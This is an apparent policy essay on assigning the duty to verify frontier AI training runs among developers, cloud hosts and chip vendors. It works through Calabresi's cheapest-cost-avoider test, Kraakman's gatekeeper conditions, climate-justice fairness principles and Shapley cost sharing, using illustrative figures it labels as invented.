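The least-cost principle assigns the duty to check to the company for which the cost of checking plus the expected harm from missed violations is lowest. Lawyers and economists developed it for accidents, to decide whether the injurer or the victim should bear a loss. A cloud host, for example, has to bill for chip-hours anyway, and California could detect an undeclared run from a bill for 26.5 million of them.

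### The cheapest cost avoider

In "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960), the economist Ronald Coase considered what would happen if bargaining were free. Suppose an accident would do $100 of damage, and the injurer could prevent it for $5 or the victim for $50. If the law leaves prevention to the victim, the victim can pay the injurer $20 to take the $5 precaution, and both gain. With free bargaining, people will choose the cheaper precaution wherever the law puts the duty. But real bargaining takes time and money, and most victims have never met the injurer before the accident, so if the law puts the duty on the wrong party, it may stay there.

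Guido Calabresi, a law professor at Yale, defined the "cheapest cost avoider" through a hypothetical bargain in "The Costs of Accidents" (1970). If the law made an arbitrary person pay for accidents, the cheapest cost avoider would be the party that this person would gain most by bribing to behave differently.

*Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972), the Spanish translation of *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, explains both ideas, gives the $100 accident example, and proposes an easier question for courts. American judges often used a test named after Judge Learned Hand, under which a defendant was negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. The court had to estimate all three. Calabresi and Hirschoff wanted it to ask only which party was best placed to compare the costs and act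 on the result.

One of their examples is a product that causes one user in a million to lose a leg. A warning does little good, because users can't tell whether they are the one in a million. The manufacturer can't tell either, but it can look for a safer product or a test that identifies the people at risk. If it sold a reliable test with the product and good substitutes existed, the user might become better placed than the manufacturer.

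Legislators know even less than courts about what it costs to check a training run, so the easier question suits them. However, the company that knows most may not be the one that can act. A developer knows what is in its training data, while a host can stop the chips. Calabresi and Hirschoff accept that this can happen and would weigh each company's advantages. Their example also shows why time matters. A chip vendor can check little about today's runs, but it can design chips that make later runs easier to check.

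### A worked example

The principle can be written as a formula. For each company, add

c + mL,

where c is the cost of checking, m is the share of violations the company would miss, and L is the expected loss with no check. The lowest total wins. If a run has a 1% chance of a violation that would do $2 billion of harm, L is $20 million. The cost c includes everyone's expenses, such as the time a developer spends answering a host's questions after a false alarm.

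All the figures in this example are invented.

| Who checks | Cost, c | Share missed, m | Loss from misses, mL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $2m | 40% | $8m | $10m |
| Cloud host | $3m | 20% | $4m | $7m |
| Chip vendor | $6m | 50% | $10m | $16m |
| Nobody | $0 | 100% | $20m | $20m |

The least-cost principle favors the host. Checking by the host costs $1 million more than checking by the developer, the cheapest option, but it prevents another $4 million of expected harm. Calabresi's bribe gives the same answer. If the public faced the whole $20 million loss and could pay one company to check, its net gain would be $13 million with the host, $10 million with the developer and $4 million with the vendor.

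The stakes affect the choice. The developer's total is lower than the host's when

2 + 0.4L < 3 + 0.2L,

which means that L is below $5 million. Below about $3.3 million, no check is worth its cost. The vendor can't beat the host at any stakes with these figures, since it both costs more and misses more.

The vendor might do better if its spending covered many runs. Calabresi and Hirschoff point out that a $100 safety device costs only $10 per accident if it prevents ten equal accidents. If the vendor's $6 million paid for a feature that checked ten runs, its cost would fall to $0.6 million a run and its total to $10.6 million. The vendor would still need to cut its miss rate from 50% to below 32% to have a lower total than the host.

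A single miss rate also averages over accidental and deliberate violations, which a company may miss at different rates. Suppose the two kinds are equally common, and the developer overlooks 10% of accidental violations but conceals or ignores 70% of deliberate ones. Its average is then the 40% in the table. The host misses 20% of each kind. The developer's total would fall to $4 million if every violation were accidental, making it the best choice, but would rise to $16 million if every violation were deliberate. Its total is lower than the host's only if fewer than a quarter of violations are deliberate.

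The formula also treats L as fixed, although a good check may discourage violations. Curl and Rozenshtein cite research on crime finding that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity. A host that misses few violations might therefore also deter some, an advantage the table leaves out.

### Why bargaining may not move the duty

Suppose the law made the developer responsible for verifying the run, although the host could do it better. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, checking its own run would have an expected cost of $10 million. If the host checked the run instead, the developer would still face $4 million of expected harm, so it would pay the host up to $6 million for the check. The host would accept anything above $3 million, so they could probably agree on a price in between.

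But a developer may bear little of the harm. If it pays nothing when a violation gets through, it will keep its own $2 million check rather than buy the $3 million one, leaving the public with the extra $4 million of expected harm. A developer with something to hide has even less reason to buy a better check.

Making the developer pay for everything doesn't solve the problem if the harm could exceed its assets. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a developer with $5 billion that might cause $200 billion of harm. A $10 million safety programme would reduce the chance of disaster from 2% to 1%, a $50 million programme to 0.5%, and a $200 million programme to 0.1%. Counting the full harm, the most expensive programme is best, with a total expected cost of $400 million, compared with $1.05 billion for the middle one and $2.01 billion for the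 cheapest. But the developer can lose only its $5 billion, so its own expected costs are $205 million for the most expensive programme, $75 million for the middle one and $60 million for the cheapest. If it must pay regardless of how careful it was, it will choose the cheapest. Ramakrishnan prefers a negligence rule partly because a careful developer might then avoid liability, which gives it a reason to spend more.

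Another difficulty is that contracts have gaps. *AI and the law* (Thompson, 2024) explains that people leave these gaps because each further contingency tends to be harder to foresee and less likely to matter. Even with a detailed contract, the parties still have to find out afterwards what happened. A developer and a host would have to agree on what counts as a violation, how far the host may investigate an alarm and who pays if the chips stand idle. But they deal with each other repeatedly, which Thompson notes makes it easier to settle disputes informally. The developer may have no contract with the chip vendor.

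### Could hosts and vendors be good gatekeepers?

Giving a safety duty to a host or vendor makes it a gatekeeper, a third party that can prevent wrongdoing by withholding its service. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold such parties liable for misconduct they did not commit. He set four conditions:

- The penalties that a state can realistically impose on the wrongdoer do not deter serious misconduct.
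- The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to intervene.
- The gatekeeper can and will stop the misconduct reliably, even if the wrongdoer objects or looks for another supplier.
- Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

The condition that penalties on the developer are not enough holds for the worst harms, because a disaster could cost more than a developer owns and California's SB 53 caps its penalty at $1 million per violation. The condition may not hold for late incident reports, where a larger fine on the developer could be enough.

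Private incentives also look too weak. Hosts and vendors sell to developers and the companies that supply them, so they risk losing business if they report a customer. NVIDIA began checking locations abroad when smuggling threatened its export sales, but it has no comparable reason to look for safety violations.

Cloud hosts and chip vendors differ most in their power to stop a run. Curl and Rozenshtein compare a host to a bank that can freeze an account at once, whereas restrictions on chips take time to work. They also warn that customers may move to hosts in countries with fewer rules. A developer that needs 12,288 connected chips for ninety days can't easily move during a run, but it might choose a different host before the next one. It would have more trouble avoiding NVIDIA, which Curl and Rozenshtein say has 80 to 95% of the market for AI chip design. NVIDIA could refuse the developer's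 next shipment, but that wouldn't affect the current run.

A host can affordably check who a customer is and how much compute it used, and a vendor can affordably check where its chips are. To check most other properties, a vendor would need something like the guarantee processor, and nobody has finished building one. Hosts therefore come close to meeting Kraakman's conditions for a few properties, and vendors for one.

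Making a company liable as a gatekeeper may not be worthwhile, even if it is well suited to the role. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if it works with direct liability to deter wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives. This is hard to show, especially when the new liability is added to existing gatekeeper rules. The American remote-access rule already gives foreign hosts duties that depend partly on what they know. A host that examined workloads for safety reasons might learn something that exposed it to export penalties, so it might prefer to look less closely.

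A host would also need the customer's permission to investigate. *The New Gatekeepers*, a study of companies that enforce rules on others, explains that such companies must put a right to inspect in their contracts and punish the violations they find. It warns that a badly designed duty to enforce rules gives them broad power without accountability. For a training run, c should include the loss of secrecy and the risk of a mistaken shutdown.

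### The choice for each property

The worked example treats every violation alike, but a host that is good at measuring compute may be useless at checking data. No study has measured c and m for all three companies, so the choices below are inferred from what each company can observe.

| Property | Lowest-cost choice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who the customer is | Cloud host | It already collects identity and payment records |
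| Where the chips are | Chip vendor | Its chips can sign timed replies, so nobody has to trust the host's statement |
| Total compute | Cloud host | Bills already exist, and the customer can hardly alter them |
| Kind of workload | Cloud host | It can compare the declaration with power and network readings |
| Training data | Developer | The others would miss almost everything without access to the data |
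| Tests during training | Developer | It has the weights and runs the tests |
| Containment of the model | Developer, for most failures | It sets the model's permissions and monitors its actions |
| No undeclared runs | Cloud host, for its own chips | It can account for all the chip-hours it sells |

The choice is clearest for training data. A host that can't read the data misses every violation, so m = 1 and its total is c + L, which is worse than having no check. The developer's check is worth doing whenever c is less than (1 − m)L. If c is $2 million and L is $20 million, the check needs to catch only a little more than one violation in ten. A regulator might still distrust the result of a check that meets this low standard.

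The developer's own estimate of total compute may cost less than a report from the host. But the host's bill is harder to falsify, so the host's report is probably worth a small extra cost.

The case for having the vendor verify location depends on where the run takes place. If the chips are abroad, the host may be the company that moved them there, so its own statement about their location is weak evidence. If an inspector can easily visit the building and count the chips, a visit may cost less than a new system of signed replies. Containment also has more parts than the table shows. The host may be better at checking whether a cluster has an outside connection, while only the developer can see what its agents are trying to do.

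A vendor that only confirms a chip's location causes little disruption. If its check could also halt chips, c would have to include the cost of mistakenly interrupting legitimate work.

A legislator who insisted on one company for every property would have to add up each company's totals across the properties. The developer would probably be the best choice if most of the expected harm came from dangerous data or poor testing, and the host if most came from hidden runs. Choosing a company for each property avoids this compromise, but dividing the duty has drawbacks. A combination of checkers might also do better than any company alone.

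### Do studies of AI liability settle the matter?

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, reports that researchers tend to find developers to be the least-cost avoiders of harm from AI, and cites work by Buiten, de Streel and Peitz and by Price and Cohen. The operator who puts a system to use can also prevent some harm, but has a smaller role as the system acts more independently, or as the developer knows more about it than the operator does. Trout concludes that developers of frontier models should be strictly liable for catastrophic events, up to a limit, and that nobody else should be.

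This finding only partly applies to verification. It concerns developers and operators, and doesn't compare cloud hosts or chip vendors. It is also about preventing harm, which requires the developer to know what its model does and change it, while verification requires evidence that outsiders can accept. The developer knows more about its model than others do, which helps it prevent harm but makes its report harder for them to check. Trout doesn't rely on the developer alone for oversight, and expects insurers providing mandatory coverage to monitor the companies they insure.

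Liability can make the developer a worse source of evidence. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from testing for risks and disclosing them. Test records may help a developer show that it took reasonable care, but if the model later harms someone, they may also show that the developer knew of the danger. The court could then award punitive damages as well as compensation. Uncertainty about what caused a harm can create a similar problem. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the victims of a cyberattack may struggle to prove that the attacker used that model, whereas a developer that runs the model itself can keep logs of its use.

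Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to make sure that developers investigate risks properly, and he does not conclude that developers should escape liability. For verification, this supports requiring developers to test their models and keep records of the training data, and having someone else check that they have. It doesn't support letting a developer certify its own total compute when a host's bill is available.

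### When the costs are uncertain

Even the evidence that developers are the cheapest avoiders of harm is less settled than Trout's summary suggests. Curl and Rozenshtein call the identity of the least-cost avoider "contested", and quote Price and Cohen as finding that neither the developer nor the hospital is precisely placed to be the cheapest avoider of harm from medical AI. Trout cites the same research by Price and Cohen in favour of developers. In Curl and Rozenshtein's own example, a user relies on false medical advice from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more careful, the company offering it could have added a warning, the platform could have labelled the advice, or the user could have checked it. Even if one of these precautions were clearly the cheapest, requiring it might still be unjust.

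The available measurements of verification are not yet enough to rank the companies by cost. If the host in the worked example caught between 43% and 87% of violations, as Rahman and Tajdari's classifier did with the hardest disguises, its total cost could be between $5.6 million and $14.4 million. The developer becomes the better choice if the host catches less than 65% of violations, which is within that range. A regulator also doesn't know how often real customers would use such disguises.

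New technology can also change which company the principle chooses. Thompson recounts how railways and heavy machinery helped move the law from strict liability towards negligence, and how complex production later encouraged strict liability for products. He expects generative AI to change the cost of lawsuits more than it changes who the least-cost avoider is. For training runs, however, reliable confidential computing could reduce the cost of checking data without exposing it, while training across many sites would make any one host's records less useful. A law that names a company for each property should therefore set a date for reviewing the choice.

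The economist Mario Rizzo goes further. As *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises his argument, courts in a changing world lack the information to identify the cheaper cost avoider, so a simple rule of strict liability is better than repeated fine-tuning. Such a rule would make the law more predictable, but for verification somebody must still decide which company it should apply to. Calabresi and Hirschoff's question is useful here because it needs less precision. A legislator can be fairly confident that a host is better placed than a vendor to add up a customer's compute without knowing either company's exact costs.

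Companies can also misreport their costs. If the host in the example claimed that its check cost $7 million instead of $3 million, its apparent total would rise from $7 million to $11 million and the duty would move to the developer. A regulator should be wary of companies' claims, given the conflicting accounts of whether NVIDIA could meet the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements.

A regulator could ask for accounts or invite outside firms to bid for the work, but it would still need to know how many violations each check misses. It could estimate this by running trials with planted violations, such as a disguised training job or a prohibited sequence in a dataset, without telling the checkers which runs contain them. These trials would test the host and vendor well, but they would be a weaker test of a developer checking its own work, because a developer that reports a planted violation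 might still hide one of its own.

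## Which company do fairness principles choose?

The least-cost principle can give a company a duty merely because it already keeps a useful record. In the worked example, the duty fell to the cloud host, which might reasonably object that this is unfair because the developer created the risk and should bear the burden of checking for it. The main fairness principles assign burdens by fault, contribution to the risk, benefit received or ability to pay.

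Philosophers have worked out these principles in most detail for climate change, where countries have to share the cost of cutting emissions. Little has been written on how they apply to developers, hosts and chip vendors, so the applications below are inferences.

Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, gives a practical reason to care about fairness. No world government can force countries to cut emissions, so they are unlikely to comply unless they think their share of the cost is fair and can see others paying theirs. This reason is weaker for national laws, which can compel companies, than for voluntary commitments such as the White House Accord, which a company can abandon if it feels unfairly treated.

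### Contribution to the risk

Under the "polluter pays" principle, whoever harms others should pay to repair the damage or compensate the victims. Miller accepts this for an ordinary polluter, such as a factory that poisons a river. He doubts it can determine who should pay for a century of greenhouse gases, partly because most of the people who emitted them are dead. Simon Caney, in "Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change" (2005), adds that many early emitters could not have known they were doing harm. Neither problem arises for a training run in progress, because the companies still exist and know that regulators are worried.

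But a company's contribution to the risk from a training run is harder to measure than a country's contribution to climate change. Emissions add up, so a country's share of past emissions roughly indicates its share of the damage. A training run cannot happen without all three of its inputs (chips, a data centre and code), so each company could claim to have contributed a third of the risk, or critics could say that each contributed all of it.

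It is better to judge each company by its control over what makes one run more dangerous than another. The developer chooses the data and the training tasks, and decides whether to continue after a worrying test. The host has some influence on containment, since it runs the network. The vendor's chips are the same whether they train a forbidden model or simulate the weather. On this measure the developer contributes most and the vendor least. A vendor is a little like an oil company, whose fuel warms the planet only when someone else burns it. Critics of oil companies think selling the fuel counts as contributing to the harm, and they could say the same of a vendor that sells chips to buyers it can't inspect.

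The principle also needs some adapting, because a run that passes every check may have harmed nobody. The developer of such a run still contributes to the need for a check, much as the owner of a safe boiler creates the need for an inspection and pays for it.

### Fault

*Distributing Responsibility* (Tadros 2020) describes a widespread view that whether it is fair to make people pay compensation depends on how responsible they were for the harm. A company can contribute to a harm without being at fault. For example, a cloud host that rents chips to a customer with convincing forged papers has contributed to a hidden training run, but may have done nothing wrong. The host would be at fault if it had ignored repeated warnings from its own classifier.

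Fault can't determine who should check a run before it starts, because nobody has broken a rule yet. It is more useful afterwards. For example, if an investigation found that a developer had carelessly let a model escape, a regulator could make that developer pay for outside inspection of its next few runs.

Even then, it may be unfair to charge the whole loss to whichever company failed first. *Managing cascading disruptions through optimal liability assignment* (Gudmundsson, Hougaard and Sethuraman, 2024) studies a chain of companies in which one failure makes every later company fail too. Verification could fail in the same way. If a vendor's signed statements are worthless, so are a host's report that relies on them and a developer's proof that relies on the host. But the host and the developer might have failed anyway, so it seems fair for them to bear some of the later losses.

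Suppose, using invented figures, that the vendor's failure causes a loss of $2 million, the host's adds $3 million and the developer's adds $5 million. Suppose also that each later company pays a fifth of what it would have owed if it had been the first to fail.

| First to fail | Vendor pays | Host pays | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | $7.6m | $1.4m | $1m |
| Host | $0 | $7m | $1m |
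| Developer | $0 | $0 | $5m |

If the host fails first, it pays its own $3 million and four fifths of the developer's $5 million, a total of $7 million. If the vendor fails first, it pays its own $2 million and four fifths of that $7 million, a total of $7.6 million. If the first company to fail had to pay for everything, the vendor would owe $10 million.

Gudmundsson and colleagues prove that such sharing is also efficient in their model. When the first company to fail must pay for everything, the early companies may together spend more on prevention than all the possible losses combined. But the model treats failures as accidents that spending makes less likely, so it is of little use for analysing a developer that deliberately hides a run.

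### Benefit and ability to pay

Under the benefit principle, those who gained from an activity pay for it, even if they didn't control it. In "Give It Up for Climate Change" (2012), Edward Page defends a version in which countries pay according to what they gained from past emissions.

The chip vendor has much to lose under this principle. NVIDIA reported a net profit of $72.9 billion on revenue of $130.5 billion for the year to January 2025. CoreWeave, a specialist cloud host, reported a loss of about $0.9 billion on revenue of $1.9 billion for 2024. The New York Times reported that OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion that year on revenue of $3.7 billion. These companies have grown a great deal since, so a legislator would need newer figures. The size of a host also matters, because Amazon's cloud division, which is much larger than CoreWeave, had an operating profit of nearly $40 billion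 in 2024.

A company's total profit overstates what it gained from any one run. If the 12,288 chips in the example run cost $40,000 each, and NVIDIA makes its average profit margin of 56% on them, it earns about $275 million. But the chips will also do other work. If they last four years, the ninety-day run takes up about 6% of their life, so NVIDIA gains about $17 million from it.

Benefit is also hard to define for a developer. If it means profit, a developer that loses money owes nothing for a run it designed and started. Its investors may still have gained, because a company can become more valuable while losing money.

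In "Global Environment and International Inequality" (1999), Henry Shue defends the ability-to-pay principle, under which the parties with the most resources should normally contribute most to a common effort. He also argues that those who imposed costs on others without their consent should bear a larger burden later. For climate change, he found that both principles place the larger burden on the rich industrial countries. For training runs, they can place it on different companies, since the company with the most money may not be the one creating the risk.

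"Ability" can mean only how effective someone's help would be, or it can also include how much helping would burden them. Miller's *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001) considers a principle that the most capable person should help, and notes that it combines both factors. For example, the strongest swimmer on a beach may also be terrified of the water. A blog post, *The Capacity to Aid* (2019), argues in reply that only effectiveness affects capacity. A person in work clothes is just as able to save a drowning child as a person in a swimsuit, even though the rescue will ruin the clothes.

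For training runs, the two meanings can apply to different companies. NVIDIA could easily afford to check a developer's training data, but it can't see the data. The developer can see it but may be losing money. A rule could require the developer to do the check and the chip vendor to help pay for it.

Ability to pay can also justify exemptions. For climate change, Miller favours "equal sacrifice", which exempts societies with widespread poverty and has the others give up the same amount of economic growth per person. California's SB 53 has a similar effect because it reserves its main duties for developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

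### When the principles disagree

| Principle | Developer | Cloud host | Chip vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Large: it chooses the data, tasks and tests | Smaller: it supplies and connects the machines | Smallest: its chips suit many kinds of work |
| Fault | If it breaks a rule or is careless | If it ignores signs of a violation | If it sells to a buyer it has reason to distrust |
| Benefit | It owns the model, but may lose money | Rent for the chips | Large profits on chip sales |
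| Ability to pay | Varies | Varies widely | Strong in NVIDIA's case |

The hardest conflict is over a vendor that earns the most but decides nothing about the run. Miller's 2001 article on who has a special obligation to put a bad situation right offers a way to think about this, although it concerns people in need rather than companies. Miller thinks any one of four connections can be enough: causing the situation, being morally to blame for it, being able to help, or belonging to the same community as the victims. When several people are connected, he would compare the strength of their connections and give no principle automatic priority. In later work he added benefit as another connection.

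Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that this flexibility might let states that caused suffering, and are to blame for it, escape the duty to remedy it. Similarly, a developer might argue that a rich vendor is better able to pay, and so avoid the cost of checking its own dangerous run. Caney's "Climate Change and the Duties of the Advantaged" (2010) offers a compromise. Polluters pay first, the wealthy cover what remains, and those whose wealth came from harmful activity pay more of that remainder. Applied here, the developer would pay as much as it could, and the vendor and any large host would cover the rest.

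The companies will have favourite principles. Miller observes that countries tend to choose principles that suit their interests, but adds that arguing from principle at least stops a country from demanding that everyone else act while it does nothing. He also warns against accepting a principle because it gives the expected answer. The Accord's principle that each company answers for its own technology suits a chip vendor, since others train most of the models that run on its chips, but that doesn't make the principle wrong.

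The political theorist Iris Marion Young approached responsibility differently. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young 2005), a short version of her 2006 article of the same name, starts from clothes made in sweatshops. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes from more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. In the Philippines, its orders passed through an importer, an exporter and a contractor before reaching the factories. Clothing factory owners often break local labour laws, but small subcontractors in developing countries are often close to insolvency and under pressure from the firms above them.

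Young calls the usual way of assigning blame the liability model. It looks for someone whose voluntary and informed act caused the harm. She doesn't reject it, and she would punish a factory manager who has workers beaten. But she adds a "social connection model", in which everyone whose actions help to sustain an unjust system shares responsibility for changing it. The model has five features:

- Blaming one party does not excuse the others.
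- Normal business practices may themselves be wrong.
- The aim is mainly to prevent future harm.
- Each party shares responsibility, and nobody can isolate its exact part.
- The parties can meet the responsibility only by acting together.

Chips also pass through a chain, from NVIDIA to a server maker, a host and a developer. Under Young's model, NVIDIA's distance from the training run wouldn't excuse it from responsibility. Young considers power over the process an important reason to give some parties more responsibility than others, and NVIDIA has a great deal of power over who gets chips and what can be proved with them. That power would support a duty to build reliable attestation, or to help hosts agree on common metering methods.

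The model is much less useful for deciding who is accountable when a check on a particular run is missing, because a responsibility that nobody can divide is a poor basis for a fine. *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* (Gunnemyr, 2020) also disputes the model's starting point, arguing that taking part in a process is neither necessary nor sufficient for political responsibility. A firm that makes cooling pumps takes part in a training run but can verify almost nothing about it, while an outside auditor may be able to verify a lot.

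### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to an outcome, each may have done too little to be blamed, so nobody is held responsible. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. After a hidden training run, the developer might truthfully say that the host approved its order, the host might truthfully say that the developer lied, and the vendor might truthfully say that its chips were genuine.

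Brown (2023) discusses this problem in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a guide for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. He cites interviews with 27 people who build AI systems. They readily acknowledged harms, but nearly always thought somebody else in the supply chain should deal with them. He suggests that regulators consider four criteria when they assign duties.

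Transparency concerns what information each company can supply. For a training run, that would include the developer's training record, the host's chip-hours and the vendor's list of serial numbers. Brown warns that people may not act on published information. Incentivisation concerns who has the best reason to deal with a risk, and how a regulator can strengthen that reason at a low total cost. Efficacy concerns who can most easily find and address a risk.

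Brown illustrates efficacy with an American case from 1916, in which a court held that Buick had to test the parts of its cars before sale, because neither the buyer nor the dealer could see how Buick made the cars. A developer is in a similar position, since it combines another company's chips and data centre with its own code and data, and the public can't inspect the result. The comparison supports making the developer responsible for the whole run. The developer would then need a legal right to evidence from the host and vendor, just as Buick needed access to the parts.

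The last criterion is accountability through contracts, which can specify who must check what and who must pass on a warning. But Brown points out that small companies often can't negotiate with large suppliers. A small host is unlikely to get NVIDIA to accept liability for faulty attestation. It might also struggle to get inspection rights from a developer that rents most of the host's chips, so the law would have to set both terms.

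Brown wrote mainly about companies that develop or deploy AI systems, so the examples about chips are inferences. Two of his criteria, incentives and efficacy, are close to the least-cost principle. His concern for fairness appears mostly in his warning about unequal resources. If a regulator gives small firms duties they can't carry out, it burdens those firms and lets better-placed ones avoid responsibility.

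### Dividing a bill

The Shapley value is a more exact way to share costs. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide what a group achieves together. If companies sharing a bill joined one at a time, each would pay whatever its arrival added to the total. A company's share is the average of that payment over all possible orders of joining.

As an invented example, suppose the vendor's activity requires $1 million of checks. The host's activity requires those plus another $2 million of checks, and the developer's requires all of those plus another $3 million. The total is $6 million because the shared checks need doing only once.

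| Order of arrival | Vendor adds | Host adds | Developer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor, host, developer | $1m | $2m | $3m |
| Vendor, developer, host | $1m | $0 | $5m |
| Host, vendor, developer | $0 | $3m | $3m |
| Host, developer, vendor | $0 | $3m | $3m |
| Developer, vendor, host | $0 | $0 | $6m |
| Developer, host, vendor | $0 | $0 | $6m |
| **Average** | **$0.33m** | **$1.33m** | **$4.33m** |

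A quicker method gives the same answer. All three companies need the first $1 million of checks, so they split that cost three ways. The host and the developer split the next $2 million, and the developer alone pays the last $3 million.

The Shapley value treats equal contributors equally and charges nothing to a company that adds no cost. But the result depends on an earlier judgement about which company's activity calls for which checks. The vendor could argue that its chips need no checking until somebody trains a large model on them. Its share would then fall to zero, while the host's would rise to $1.5 million and the developer's to $4.5 million. Someone else could argue that no check would be needed if any one of the three companies were missing, in which case each would pay $2 million.

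The ability-to-pay principle gives a completely different result. The last row of the next table divides the bill by the revenues given above for OpenAI, CoreWeave and NVIDIA.

| Method | Developer | Cloud host | Chip vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, with layers of checks | $4.33m | $1.33m | $0.33m |
| Shapley value, if the risk needs all three | $2m | $2m | $2m |
| In proportion to revenue | $0.16m | $0.08m | $5.75m |

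The vendor's share in the last row is more than seventeen times its share in the first, even though the checks are the same. A legislator who uses a formula therefore still has to choose a principle.

Companies may also undo the division of costs by raising their prices. If the vendor owes $0.33 million for the example run, it can recover the money by adding about $27 to the price of each of the 12,288 chips. The host can then add that increase to the developer's rent. When supplies are scarce and buyers have few alternatives, the developer may end up paying most of the bill under any of the three methods.

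### Can a fair rule leave everyone worse off?

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue in "Fairness versus Welfare" (2002) that legislators should judge rules only by their effects on people's well-being. Their main argument is that a rule that gives fairness any independent weight will sometimes make everyone worse off.

Requiring the developer to do the check, on the grounds that fairness assigns it to whoever created the risk, can leave the developer, the host and the public all worse off than if the host did it for a fee. In the earlier figures for a single run, a check by the developer costs the developer $2 million and leaves the public with $8 million of expected harm. A check by the host costs the host $3 million and leaves the public with $4 million of expected harm. Suppose the host did the check for a fee of $3.5 million, with the developer paying $1.5 million and taxpayers $2 million.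 The developer would save $0.5 million, the host would earn $0.5 million, and the public's total burden, including the tax, would fall from $8 million to $6 million.

Kaplow and Shavell also give a general proof. Suppose each person would be as well off in outcome A as in outcome B, but a fairness principle ranks A higher. If B is then changed to make everyone very slightly better off, and the change is too small to reverse the ranking, the principle still ranks A higher even though everyone would be better off in B.

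Howard Chang, another legal scholar, questioned the last step. A legislator could care about fairness but stop applying it whenever it would make everyone worse off. That would block the proof, but it would also let a very small gain change the decision abruptly. Jules Coleman, a legal philosopher, objected in "The Grounds of Welfare" (2003) that proving fairness and welfare conflict doesn't show which should give way.

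A more practical reply is that few choices about verification help or harm everyone at once. The host gains in the example only because somebody pays it. If a law orders the host to do the check, the host loses $3 million while the public gains, so the argument about making everyone worse off no longer applies. Kaplow and Shavell allow legislators to consider how well-being is distributed, and they count people's taste for fairness as part of well-being. So they might also favour paying the host, but for different reasons.

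Their argument is strongest against using fairness to decide who carries out a check, and much weaker against using it to decide who pays. Gudmundsson and colleagues find something similar in their model, where rules that give each company the right incentive to prevent its own failures still leave considerable freedom to redistribute the remaining costs.

Calabresi, who developed the idea of the cheapest cost avoider, gave accident law two goals in "The Costs of Accidents" (1970), justice and the reduction of costs. He treated justice as a limit on how society may reduce costs, and thought it easier to recognise an unjust arrangement than to define a just one. In verifying training runs, this limit would exclude some low-cost options, such as letting a host read every customer's private files to catch one violator, or fining a host for a forgery that nobody could have detected. It would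 not determine which of the remaining options to choose, but the least-cost principle could.

### Fairness to the people at risk

Whether NVIDIA should pay $0.33 million or $5.75 million can seem unimportant beside the harm a dangerous model might do. Companies don't suffer, although their owners, employees and customers bear the costs. Shareholders chose to invest in a risky business, while most of the people a model might hurt did not choose that risk, and many may gain little from the training run.

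The public's interests can also conflict with the least-cost principle. Suppose one arrangement costs the companies $2 million and leaves the public with $8 million of expected harm, while another costs the companies $8 million and leaves $2 million of expected harm. Both total $10 million, so the principle gives no reason to choose one over the other. The second is clearly fairer to the public, because those who profit from the run pay more and those exposed to it lose less. Fairness might even justify a somewhat higher total.

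Shue's principle about burdens that others never accepted supports this view and also affects who should have primary responsibility. People at risk need a company that they can identify, that can pay a penalty and that can't excuse itself by blaming the other two. For the run as a whole, the developer fits best if it has enough money or insurance, because it started the run and controls most of what makes it dangerous. But people at risk also need evidence they can trust, and they gain nothing from a rule that makes the developer certify its own total compute, even if that seems the fairest way to divide responsibility between the companies.

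Young cites research finding that employer-run monitoring of sweatshops often fails when workers have no meaningful part in it. The workers knew what happened in the factories and had the strongest interest in changing it. But people exposed to a dangerous model usually know nothing about how the developer trained it. The closest equivalents to the factory workers are the developer's own staff, who may see a skipped test or a false record, and the outside evaluators working beside them. Protecting whistleblowers and publishing evaluators' conclusions would help the public whichever company pays for the checks.

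Fairness between companies can still affect public safety. A small host that must pay as much as Amazon might go out of business, leaving developers with fewer hosts and regulators with fewer independent records to compare. A company that thinks it is paying for a rival's risks may do the minimum or challenge the rule in court. Legislators can often address these problems through fees, exemptions or a levy on chip sales, and still assign the check to the company that can do it best.

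## When is sharing the duty worth the extra cost and distance?

After a legislator has given each check to the company best placed to do it, they still have to decide whether a second company should check the same thing. For example, the developer and the cloud host can each total a run's compute from separate records. Requiring both totals costs more than relying on the host, but a false figure would then have to pass both companies' checks.

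Companies can share the duty in several ways. Under a divided duty, each company checks a different property, with the host checking compute and the developer checking data. Under an overlapping duty, two companies check the same property, and only this arrangement gives a second chance to catch a violation that one of them missed. Under a joint duty, the companies answer together for the result and decide among themselves who does the work.

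### The case for one company

When one company has the whole duty, a regulator knows whom to ask about a missing check and whom to fine. Nobody pays twice for the same work either. If the host and the vendor both looked up a customer in the same company register, the second search would add little.

Giving the duty to one party can also mean that whoever does the check has direct access to the evidence. If a law made the cloud host and the chip vendor co-sign the developer's report on its training data, they would depend on the developer for the evidence, and their signatures might make the report look more reliable than it is.

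A joint duty may also lead each company to do less. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies groups whose members' individual efforts nobody can observe. The paper is about pay, but a similar problem arises with penalties. Suppose the developer, the host and the vendor can each spend $1 million on better checks, which would prevent $2 million of expected harm. The law fines them the full amount of any harm, split equally. A company that spends $1 million lowers its own expected fine by only $0.67 million, so none of them spends anything. The public suffers $6 million of expected harm that $3 million of checks would have prevented.

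Changing the split doesn't help, because a company's investment pays for itself only if the company bears at least half of the fine, and three companies can't each bear half. Holmstrom showed more generally that when outsiders see only a team's total output, no rule that divides exactly that total among the members can make the best level of effort stable.

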